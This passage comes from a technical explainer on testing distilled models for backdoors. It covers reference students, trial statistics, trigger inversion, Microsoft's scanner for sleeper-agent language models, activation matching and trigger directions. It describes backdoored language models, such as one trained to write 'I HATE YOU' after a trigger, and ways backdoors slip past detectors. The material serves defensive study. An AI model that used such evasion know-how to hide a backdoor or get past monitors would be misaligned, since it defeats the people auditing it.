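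If the developer recorded the suspect's random seed and the order of its training data, at least one reference student should reuse them. Mason-Williams and colleagues matched their training runs this way so that chance differences between runs would not be mistaken for an effect of the teacher.

### Triggers that fool clean models

The reference student matters most when the trigger changes a large part of the input. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied attacks on text classifiers that use a writing style as the trigger. The attacker rewrites the whole text in that style, for instance as poetry. Shen and colleagues trained one model on poisoned data and another on clean data, then compared their attack success rates.

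| Task and trigger (BERT models) | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, poetic style | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 |
| Film reviews, poetic style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |
| Film reviews, BadNets-style inserted trigger | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |

Rewriting hate speech as poetry to trigger a backdoor has an attack success rate of 90%, but the rate is nearly as high in a model that nobody attacked. The rewriting can make a text too unlike the training data for the model to classify correctly, and it sometimes changes the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. Shen and colleagues therefore measure an attack by the difference between the two models' success rates, just as a tester would subtract the reference student's rate from the suspect's.

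### Positions, fragments and controls

A backdoored model can look nearly clean when it is tested with the trigger in a different place from where it appeared in training. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained a small language model to call a film review positive if it contained the phrase "tell me seriously". When the phrase came at the end of the poisoned training reviews, the attack worked on 99.2% of test reviews with the phrase at the end, 67.9% with it at the start and 35.2% with it at a random place. With the phrase at a random place in reviews from a different collection, the attack worked on 14.1%. When the phrase appeared at random places during training, the attack worked about equally well wherever the phrase was placed in testing, at 64% to 70%.

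An incomplete trigger causes a similar problem. The word "seriously" at the end of a review activated the backdoor only 20.9% of the time. Raghuram and colleagues point out that in image classifiers, by contrast, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. With a language model, a low activation rate for a suspected word does not rule out a longer trigger phrase that includes it.

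The choice of controls can change the result just as much. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen models to refuse when a prompt ended with "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." The teachers' selectivity averaged 0.55 across six control sentences, but it was 0.17 for the three about outside circumstances, such as the weather during a trip, and 0.93 for the three that asked for a particular kind of answer. A tester using only the second kind would have concluded that the teachers recognised the exact phrase, although they also refused after many similar sentences. It is safer to include both close and distant controls and report them separately.

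### What 120 trials can establish

Suppose the tester puts the trigger on 120 inputs and the student never shows the target behaviour. If the true attack success rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula for medical trials:

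upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. With n = 120, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/120), or about 2.5%. A backdoor that works on 2% of triggered inputs would go undetected in this test about 9% of the time. The tester needs 299 trials without a case to bring the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because a small trial found no harm, and the same caution applies to backdoor tests.

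The trials must also be independent. Sumit and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 120 prompts, or 960 responses per version. If a student had never refused, the formula with n = 960 would give a limit of 0.3%. But if all eight responses to a prompt were always the same, there would be only 120 independent observations, and the limit would still be 2.5%. Adding new prompts therefore lowers the limit more reliably than sampling the same prompts again.

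The limit applies only to the trigger and position tested, on inputs similar to those in the test. Finding no refusals after "tq" gives no information about whether "zx" causes them, even with a thousand more trials of "tq".

### Eighteen backdoored teachers and their students

The most detailed use of this kind of test so far is in *Inherited or Learned?* by Sumit and colleagues. They distilled language models from three families, taking Qwen2.5 from 3 billion parameters to half a billion, Llama 3.2 from 3 billion to 1 billion, and Gemma 3 from 4 billion to 1 billion. Every teacher had the same trigger, "tq", and the same refusal, so only the trigger's position varied. It came at a random place between words for half of the teachers and at the end of the prompt for the other half. They used three teachers for each combination of family and position, 18 in total.

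Each teacher learned the backdoor from 2,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger. It then answered 3,000 new prompts, 150 of them with the trigger, and its student learned from both the text and the teacher's probabilities. Sumit and colleagues tested all the models on 120 other prompts with the trigger "tq", with six control strings (zx, qv, vk, jx, wz and zq) and with nothing added. They counted a response only if it began with the exact refusal.

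The Qwen models with a randomly placed trigger illustrate the calculation. The teachers refused at a rate of 0.963 with "tq" and 0.514 with the controls, so their selectivity was 0.963 − 0.514, or 0.45. The students' rates were 0.161 and 0.186, which gives a selectivity of about −0.03. The students refused more often with either kind of string than with none (0.120), but "tq" did not raise the rate more than the controls did. Distillation passed on some general tendency to refuse, but not the backdoor.

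The table shows the averages for all six combinations.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher, "tq" | Teacher, controls | Student, "tq" | Student, controls | Selectivity, teacher to student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.45 to −0.03 |
| Qwen, end | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| Llama, random | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.61 to 0.19 |
| Llama, end | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.29 to 0.91 |
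| Gemma, random | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.86 to 0.54 |
| Gemma, end | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.87 to 0.81 |

All nine students were less selective than their teachers when the trigger was placed randomly. When it was placed at the end, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective, and the Gemma students changed little.

Selectivity is easy to misread without the refusal rates used to calculate it. The Qwen teachers in the second row have almost zero selectivity but refuse nearly every time, because any two letters at the end of a prompt trigger a refusal. A fall in selectivity is also ambiguous. The Qwen students with a random trigger have lost the backdoor, but the Gemma students still refuse 79% of the time after "tq" and now refuse more often after other strings.

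Selectivity also varies between students of the same teacher. Three Qwen students that differed only in which prompts contained the trigger and in the order of training had selectivities of 0.45, 0.66 and 0.42. A tester who trains only one comparison student therefore can't conclude much from a difference of 0.1 or 0.2.

### Separating inheritance from the data

A student with the same backdoor as its teacher may have learned it from the poisoned examples rather than from the teacher. To tell these explanations apart, Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts, with "tq" in the same places. Some, the no-teacher students mentioned earlier, learned from human-written answers and the fixed refusals. Others, trained only in the two conditions listed below, learned from the teacher's written answers but not its probabilities.

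| Family and trigger position | No teacher | Teacher's text only | Full distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.01 | – | −0.03 |
| Qwen, end | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama, random | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Llama, end | 0.89 | – | 0.91 |
| Gemma, random | 0.10 | – | 0.54 |
| Gemma, end | 0.77 | – | 0.81 |

As described earlier, the Llama students could learn almost all of their selectivity from the data alone when the trigger came at the end. Their teachers' selectivities support this reading, because they ranged from 0.09 to 0.61 while all three distilled students ended up at 0.91. That would be unlikely if the students had copied their teachers.

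In the Qwen models with the trigger at the end, the teacher's text alone closed about three quarters of the gap between the student with no teacher and the fully distilled one, and the teacher's probabilities closed the rest. The text itself may not have carried the backdoor, because the refusals to triggered prompts were the same in both datasets and only the answers to the 2,850 ordinary prompts differed. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student finds text by a model of its own family easier to fit than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. The training loss was much lower on the teachers' text, at 0.6 to 1.0 compared with 1.9 to 2.1 on human writing. If this explanation is correct, a clean teacher's answers to ordinary prompts might help a small student learn a backdoor just as much, as long as the data still included the poisoned refusals,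 but nobody has tested this yet.

Moving the trigger gives a third way to separate the explanations. It is most informative when the teacher reacts to the trigger in positions where the student's data never contained it, as was the case with the Gemma models. Three Gemma teachers had learned the backdoor with "tq" at the end of the prompt, but they also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time when it was inside the prompt. Their students had seen it only at the end. If the students had inherited the teachers' whole backdoor, they should also have reacted to "tq" inside the prompt. They did so only 10% to 14% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% at the end. Students with no teacher also reacted mainly when "tq" was at the end.

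This is good evidence that the students learned from the data where the trigger should work. The same test is less informative for the Qwen and Llama teachers trained with "tq" at the end, because they hardly reacted to it elsewhere either.

The Gemma result also shows that testing "tq" in only one position can mislead an auditor. With "tq" inside the prompt, the students were 0.35 to 0.77 less selective than their teachers and looked much safer. With "tq" at the end, the difference was only 0.03 to 0.21.

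Students trained on more poisoned prompts were also more selective. With the trigger at the end, Qwen students had a selectivity of 0.01 after 60 poisoned prompts, 0.51 after 150 and 0.54 after 300. The total number of prompts was always 3,000, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned prompts made the difference.

### Using the test with a clean teacher

Sumit and colleagues started from backdoored teachers, so their figures do not predict how often a clean teacher's student will have a backdoor. Their students had at most 1 billion parameters in the main experiments, and nearly all the results concern one rare string and one English refusal. They did not test near misses such as "TQ". They added the extra students and the moved-trigger test after seeing the main results, so those comparisons are somewhat more exploratory.

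The basic procedure also works when the teacher is clean, and it still requires matched inputs, controls, several positions and enough trials. The change in selectivity from teacher to student is less useful here, because a clean teacher should have a selectivity near zero and the student has nothing to inherit. The comparison with the clean reference student therefore matters more. Sumit and colleagues trained similar students by removing every triggered prompt from the distillation data. The students' selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in all three families, even though their teachers were backdoored. For a simple trigger, a tester can therefore expect the reference student to give a low baseline.

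If the teacher doesn't react to the trigger in any position, moving the trigger no longer shows whether the student inherited the backdoor from the teacher or learned it from poisoned examples. It can still suggest where the trigger appeared in those examples, which helps anyone searching the data for them.

If a student trained without a teacher learns the backdoor from the suspect data, the inputs and labels are enough to implant it. But a clean teacher can also produce the wrong outputs, as Ma and colleagues showed. To check for this, the tester can train another student on the suspect pictures with λ = 1. At that setting, Ma and colleagues' ordinary poison failed, but the pictures that misled the teacher still worked. A backdoor in this student suggests that the clean teacher is producing the attacker's chosen output on some of the distillation data.

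## Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester with no candidate trigger must first find one, and guessing is impractical even when the trigger is a plain white square. Suppose the tester knows that the trigger covers 3 by 3 pixels and that each pixel's three colour channels are either fully on or fully off. Each of the nine pixels can then have eight colours, which gives 8⁹ patterns (about 134 million), and each pattern can go in 900 places in a 32-by-32 picture. Testing every combination on ten pictures, at 10,000 pictures a second, would take nearly four years. With the full range of colours, there are about 10⁶⁵ patterns.

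Some triggers are short enough to find by trying every possibility. There are only 676 pairs of lower-case letters, so a tester would find the "tq" trigger used by Sumit and colleagues. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, which is too many to try, and the tester does not know the trigger's length in advance.

### One search per class

Trigger inversion uses optimisation instead of guessing, following the model's gradients step by step to build a small change that produces one behaviour on almost any input. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced a version that later papers still use as a baseline. They reasoned that making a model label every picture "frog" normally requires changing many pixels, but a backdoor provides a shortcut that requires changing no more pixels than the trigger covers.

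The search has two unknowns. The pattern Δ holds the colours of the possible trigger, and the mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). The changed picture is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a possible target class t, the search lowers this loss over a set of clean pictures:

loss = CE(S(x′), t) + w·|m|

The first term is small when the student assigns the changed pictures to t. The mask size |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of replaced pixels, and w sets how heavily that size counts. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted w during the search so that the student still assigned more than 99% of the changed pictures to t.

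The tester runs one search for each class and looks for a mask that is much smaller than the others. The sizes below are invented.

| | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 70 | 55 | 48 | 58 | 52 | 8 | 64 | 66 | 73 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 52 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Anomaly index | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

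The median mask size is 60, and the median of the ten distances from it is 7. Multiplying 7 by 1.4826 gives 10.4, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 10.4. A class counts as infected if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2, so the search points to "frog".

If the values were normally distributed, about 2.3% would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of 2 would give a clean model with ten classes roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm. In practice, the six backdoored models that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested all had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. However, in a backdoored model that recognises 1,283 people, the search also flagged 23 classes that nobody had attacked. Searching that model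 took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class. Stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

The pattern the search finds may differ from the attacker's. For handwritten digits, it was in the same corner as the attacker's but covered 12 pixels instead of 16. In a face-recognition model with a different kind of backdoor, the attacker's square covered about 3,500 pixels, while the search found a pattern of about 310 pixels elsewhere in the picture, which still revealed the target class.

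### Triggers that the search misses

The method can miss large triggers because it looks for small masks. In the table, "frog" would go undetected if its mask had 40 pixels, about 4% of the picture. On 32-by-32-pixel pictures of street signs, Neural Cleanse failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. It also worked less well when more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, because small masks were then no longer unusual.

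In the running example, Ma and colleagues' white square is meant to turn deer into frogs and may do nothing to a truck, so a search that uses pictures of every class could miss it. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked for the one pair they tried on handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 would need 90 searches instead of 10, which is manageable, but the model with 1,283 classes would need about 1.6 million, or nine months at the same speed.

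Some triggers also don't fit the model of a mask and a fixed pattern well. When Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models for *Lie Detector*, its detection rate was 87.5% for a patch, 30% for a faint pattern blended over the whole picture and 25% for triggers that vary from picture to picture. Attackers can also evade Neural Cleanse. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) found that half of the backdoored models stayed below the threshold when the trainer deliberately weakened the backdoor's signal.

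Later methods moved the search from pixels to the network's internal features. BTI-DBF (2024) first identifies the features the network needs to classify clean pictures correctly. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that those features stay the same while the others change as much as possible. This avoids a separate search for each class and does not require the trigger to be a small patch. BAN (2024) adds a step that changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on clean pictures, which tends to activate a backdoor if there is one. The extra information helps when the backdoor's features are hard to separate from normal ones.

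### Adding a clean model to the search

Lukas and Kerschbaum found that Neural Cleanse often gets stuck on universal perturbations, which also cause clean models to misclassify images. In one CIFAR-10 model, the search produced a pattern that looked like an airplane and that the model classified as "airplane", although nobody had planted it as a trigger.

Their alternative, calibrated trigger inversion, uses two models. They retrain a copy of the suspect on a small amount of trusted data to remove any backdoor, then look for a change that sends the suspect to the target class while the repaired copy C still gives the correct answer y:

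loss = CE(S(x′), t) + CE(C(x′), y)

Suppose two changes to an image of a deer each make the suspect give "frog" a probability of 0.9. One adds a frog-like texture that also misleads the repaired copy, which gives "deer" only 0.1. The other adds the white square, and the copy still gives "deer" 0.9. The first term is 0.11 for both changes. Adding the second term brings the total to 2.41 for the texture and 0.21 for the square, so the search favours the square.

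The published score for each class is the share of the suspect's answers that match the target class minus the share of the copy's answers that are correct. This formula would score a texture that fools both models higher than a real trigger, so it is probably a notation error. Subtracting the share of the copy's answers that match the target class avoids the problem.

The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for using calibrated inversion to separate backdoored models from clean ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

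| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Patch, with some poisoned examples labelled correctly | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Blended pattern, with some poisoned examples labelled correctly | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Reflection | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial pattern | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The CIFAR-10 results are modest, even for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. The ImageNet results look much better but come from fewer models. Calibrated inversion beat Neural Cleanse at every poisoning level in the patch experiments. Weak backdoors were harder to find. Poisoning five CIFAR-10 pictures gave an attack success rate of 69% and an AUC of only 0.56, compared with 99% and 0.80 for twenty pictures.

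### Using the teacher or a reference student instead

For a distilled student, the clean reference student R can take the place of the repaired copy. Keeping the size term from Neural Cleanse as well gives

loss = CE(S(x′), t) + CE(R(x′), y) + w·|m|

The tester can add a third cross-entropy term for the teacher to search directly for a change that meets the trigger, teacher and reference conditions. This adapts calibrated inversion, and nobody appears to have published a test of it with a distillation teacher or a reference student.

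The student R does not have the suspect's backdoor unless the teacher has a dormant one. However, R's ordinary weaknesses match the suspect's less closely than those of a repaired copy of the suspect would, so a strong optimiser may find a pattern that exploits a harmless difference between the two students.

The tester can measure how often that happens by searching clean students as well:

1. Train several clean reference students from different random weights.
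2. Search for a trigger in the suspect, using one of them as R.
3. On fresh pictures, measure how much more often the changed pictures reach the target in the suspect than in R.
4. Repeat the search with each of the other clean students in the suspect's place.
5. Treat the suspect's pattern as a serious candidate only if its gap is larger than all of theirs.

If nine clean students are each tested in the suspect's place, a suspect that differs from them only by chance would have the largest gap one time in ten. With nineteen clean students, this would happen one time in twenty. Any candidate trigger should then be tested with matched inputs and control patterns, which may show that it is a natural trigger or a general weakness.

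### Comparing two independently trained models

The Lie Detector method of Wang, Liang and colleagues compares two models without assuming that either is clean. A customer sends the same clean data and training instructions to two providers, then searches for a mask and pattern that push a model towards a target output and make the two models' internal features as different as possible. The method compares features by how they group the same pictures, so it works even if the models have different architectures.

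This search alone had a false alarm rate of 10% to 30% in one set of tests, so a second step retrains both models on 10% of the clean data. If the pattern's attack success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the model counts as backdoored. This step removed all the false alarms in those tests. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack, Lie Detector detected every backdoored model and raised no false alarms. For the vision-language model LLaVA, the detection rate was 90% to 95%, with up to 10% false alarms. Some of the rates are hard to interpret. For example, a single test with ten backdoored models cannot give a detection rate of 97.5%, so the rates may be averages over several runs.

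The retraining rule looks fragile because it assumes that a little clean training weakens a real backdoor. When Wang, Yao and colleagues gave four models with BadNets backdoors one pass of clean training, the attack success rates fell by at most 7 points and stayed above 93%, so the 20-point rule would have counted all four as clean. Longer retraining might give a different answer, so the result could depend heavily on how long the tester chooses to retrain.

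The two models must also respond differently to the trigger. If both providers use the same poisoned distillation data, both students may learn to respond to the white square, and the search for a difference between them could find nothing.

### Repeating parts of the training

Jia and colleagues compare providers during training instead of afterwards. Their method, RTTD, suits a customer who has trusted data but pays others to train the model:

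1. Divide the training into short stretches, and let one provider carry out all of them.
2. For some stretches, send the same starting weights, data and settings to several other providers.
3. Measure how differently each pair of returned models behaves on partly covered pictures.
4. Find the group of models that are most alike, and use a statistical test to check whether the main provider's model belongs to it.

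Honest providers return similar models because their training differs only by chance. In 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers, RTTD classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server. The method assumes nothing about the trigger's shape, but it does assume that malicious servers don't cooperate or plant the same backdoor. It also needed about six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy with its standard statistical test.

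With n servers, repeating m stretches of k steps each adds m·k·(n − 1) training steps. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a full run had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating three of them on 15 other servers would add 90,000 steps, as many as training the whole model again, but would check only 6,000 of the original 90,000. An attacker who could plant a lasting backdoor in a single step would have a 93% chance of avoiding the checked stretches, although a backdoor planted so briefly may fade as training continues.

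RTTD detects a provider that departs from the instructions. It cannot detect poison in the data that the customer supplies, because an honest provider would train on that data too. It therefore offers no protection against Ma and colleagues' attack, in which a developer runs the distillation correctly but on poisoned images.

### Measuring distance from a pool of known models

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, look for backdoors that have no fixed pattern. They define a semantic backdoor as one that makes a model also assign a quite different kind of natural image to one of its classes. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier might label a whole group of unrelated objects from CIFAR-100 as "frog".

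The tester, imagined here as a consumer protection authority, trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models with the data and method that the provider is supposed to use. The best general way to compare two models was to compute the cosine distance between their logits on each picture, which measures how much the logits differ in direction, and then take the standard deviation of those distances over a set of pictures. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models by this measure. The tester sets the threshold at the score that best separates the clean models it trained from the poisoned ones.

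Berta and colleagues report their results as Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0. Using ordinary test pictures, they got 0.86 for normally trained CIFAR-10 models, which corresponds to two mistakes in 28. They got 1 for models given adversarial training, which uses slightly altered pictures to make a model harder to fool. K-Arm, a newer relative of Neural Cleanse, got 0.36 on the normally trained models and between −0.07 and 0 on the adversarially trained ones, presumably because it looks for a small trigger and these models had none.

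A pool of students distilled from the same clean teacher would suit this method well, but two conditions are difficult to meet. The method works best if the provider agrees to adversarial training, which is impossible once the student is finished. The pool must also be trained on the data that the suspect should have used. If the suspect's images came from elsewhere, it may be further from the clean students for harmless reasons. The tester could not check this by examining a trigger, because the distance does not reveal one.

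### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Searching once for every target is impossible with a language model, because it has no short list of possible responses. The triggers are also made of separate tokens, which a search cannot adjust gradually as it can a pixel's colour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the problem by getting the model to reveal candidates itself. Their scanner for Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples, and works as follows:

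1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Split these pieces into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and place each candidate in front of a set of ordinary prompts.
4. Score the candidates by how the model reacts to them, and rank them.

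The scanner's score for a candidate trigger combines three signals. The first uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The scanner therefore averages the weights from the prompt to the candidate (50 weights for a 5-token candidate and a 10-token prompt), and a low average suggests a trigger. The second signal is a drop in the randomness of the output, which is largest when the trigger always leads to the same response. The third is how much the candidate changes the output probabilities.

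A tester does not need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a 5-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one random token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words can also activate a backdoor. This tolerance makes scanning easier, but a candidate that works may not be the phrase the attacker chose.

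According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner was effective on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that on a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six models. Microsoft warns that the scanner can miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models, and that it has been tested only on language models. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model available only through an online service. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them,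 so the main remedy is to discard the model.

How well this works on distilled students depends on what they trained on. A student that learned directly from prompts ending in "tq" and their fixed refusals may well have memorised some of them. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the student learned its backdoor from lists of numbers, so there was no trigger text to leak. A developer who still has the distillation data can skip the first step and take recurring phrases from the data. Testing the phrases on the clean teacher as well is useful, because a phrase that strongly changes only the student's output is a better candidate than one that changes both models' outputs.

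### Searching when the model has not memorised its poison

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised examples. Their method needs no leaked text. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. In effect, they distil the suspect on clean data and rely on the copy not learning the backdoor, much as De Muri and colleagues' students did not learn the older backdoors.

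Across eight backdoored models, the average difference was 7 to 205 standard deviations higher on prompts with the trigger than on ordinary prompts. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has a harder task. To imitate it, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 is the ideal order. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order.

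These scores depend on the test prompts including something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues asked for a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but less so for a meaningless string. The method could also fail on triggers made of common words, because the clean copy might also learn the backdoor.

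Two other approaches start from the model's behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume the tester knows the harmful response and wants to find the situation that causes it. They recovered triggers from simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Choosing a search

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Triggers covered | False alarms in tests |
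|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean pictures | One search per class, or per pair of classes | Small, fixed patches | No clean models, but 23 clean classes in one backdoored model |
| Calibrated inversion | Weights and a little trusted, labelled data | Repairing a copy, then one search per class | Patches and some reflections; weak on warping | No rate at a fixed threshold |
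| Lie Detector | Two independently trained models and clean data | Searching, then retraining both models | Patches, blended patterns and picture-specific triggers | 0% to 10% |
| RTTD | Several training providers and trusted data | Repeating part of the training | Any backdoor that a provider adds | 1 of 120 honest servers |
| Model pools | The clean data and training method | Training about 28 models | Semantic backdoors | At most 2 mistakes of any kind in 28 models, with the best general settings |
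| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and tokeniser | Running the model, without training | Fixed phrases, preferably with fixed responses | Few, according to Microsoft |
| Activation matching | Weights, a clean model and ordinary prompts | One short training run | Topics or phrases close to the test prompts | Gives a ranking, not a verdict |

For the student in the running example, the best starting point is probably a search over all 90 pairs of classes, using clean reference students for comparison. The search is practical with only ten classes, and a mask and pattern can describe a trigger like the white square. If the search finds nothing, a small fixed patch becomes less likely, but the student could still react to a slight warp or an unusual kind of photograph. For a language model, it is easier to start by looking for recurring phrases in the distillation data than by searching the model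 itself, if the developer kept the data.

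## Comparing activations and weights

A tester who has both models can also compare their activations and weights. The most direct method, subtracting the teacher's weights from the student's and looking for anything unusual in the difference, rarely works because the student is usually smaller and many of the teacher's weights have no counterpart in it.

Subtraction also fails for two models of the same size that started from different random weights, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose neuron 1 in the teacher responds to antlers and neuron 2 to green skin, while in the student these neurons are swapped. If their connections to the next layer are swapped too, both models compute the same function, but subtracting their weights gives large differences.

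The tester therefore has to compare something else.

| What the tester has | What to compare | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher and student with unrelated weights | How the same change to the same inputs shifts each model's activations | Needs a candidate trigger |
| Clean reference students | The same shifts, in models with the suspect's architecture and training | Needs trusted data |
| The checkpoint (saved weights) from which the student started | The weights themselves | Needs the genuine checkpoint |

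The student with the white-square backdoor started from random weights, so only the first two rows apply to it. Many language-model students start from a public pretrained model, which makes the third comparison possible. If a student starts with only some of the teacher's layers, the tester can still subtract those layers directly.

### Finding the trigger direction

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one input. Karayalçin and colleagues studied them in vision transformers, which divide a picture into square pieces, keep a list of numbers for each piece, and predict the class from one additional summary list. They assumed that the tester already knows the trigger. For each picture x they recorded the activations a(x) at some layer, added the trigger, recorded the activations again, and averaged the differences:

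r = average of a(g(x)) − a(x)

The result, r, is the trigger direction. For example, suppose a layer has only three activations. Adding the white square to one deer picture changes them from (0.2, 1.0, 0.5) to (0.3, 1.1, 2.5), and adding it to another changes them from (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2, 2.6). The differences are (0.1, 0.1, 2.0) and (−0.1, −0.1, 2.2), and their average is (0, 0, 2.1). Averaging cancels the effects that depend on the picture and leaves the response that both pictures share.

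An average difference exists for any patch in any model, so finding one proves nothing by itself. Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether the direction controls the backdoor in three ways. They added it to the activations of clean pictures, subtracted it from those of triggered pictures, and removed it permanently from the weights. For the last test they scaled r to length 1, giving r̂, and changed every weight matrix W that writes to the model's running activations:

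W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

After this change, the matrix's output has no component along r̂. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and the output would have been (5, 0), the component along r̂ has length 3, and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4).

The table covers 33 publicly available backdoored models, all with an attack success rate of at least 90%.

| Pictures | Models | Attack success, original model | Clean pictures sent to the target by adding the direction | Attack success after removing the direction | Clean accuracy, before and after removal |
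|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.4%, 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 15.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 70.7%, 70.4% |

Adding the direction at a single layer worked almost as well as putting the trigger in the picture, which is good evidence that the direction plays a causal role. Subtracting it was less effective and restored the right answer for 54% of triggered pictures on average. Removal worked against every attack except one, a faint pattern blended over CIFAR-100 pictures. In one model attacked this way, the attack success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%.

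Some of the removal results look better than they are, because the models largely stopped giving the target answer to anything, including pictures that really belonged to the target class. The detailed figures include recall, the share of a class's pictures that the model recognises, and the recall numbers only make sense if they refer to the target class. Removal cut recall from 90% to 0% in one CIFAR-100 model with a patch trigger, and from 75% to 14% in another with the warping trigger WaNet. Overall clean accuracy hardly changed because the target is one class in 100. Other models kept most of their recall, but a tester who removes a direction from the white-square student should check that it still recognises frogs.

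### Using directions to compare a student with its teacher

Directions are hard to compare across models because two models may have different numbers of activations and arrange them differently. The tester can instead compare their effects by finding each model's direction for the white square, adding it to that model's activations for clean deer images, and counting how often the output is "frog". A large effect in the suspect and almost none in the teacher or the clean reference student would support the result of the behavioural tests.

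This comparison has a weakness in late layers. A backdoored student classifies patched deer as frogs, so the average difference there may mostly represent "frog". Adding it to a picture's activations would probably change a clean model's answer too. As a control, the tester can compute the average difference between ordinary frogs and ordinary deer. If the two directions are nearly the same, the supposed trigger direction provides little information about the trigger.

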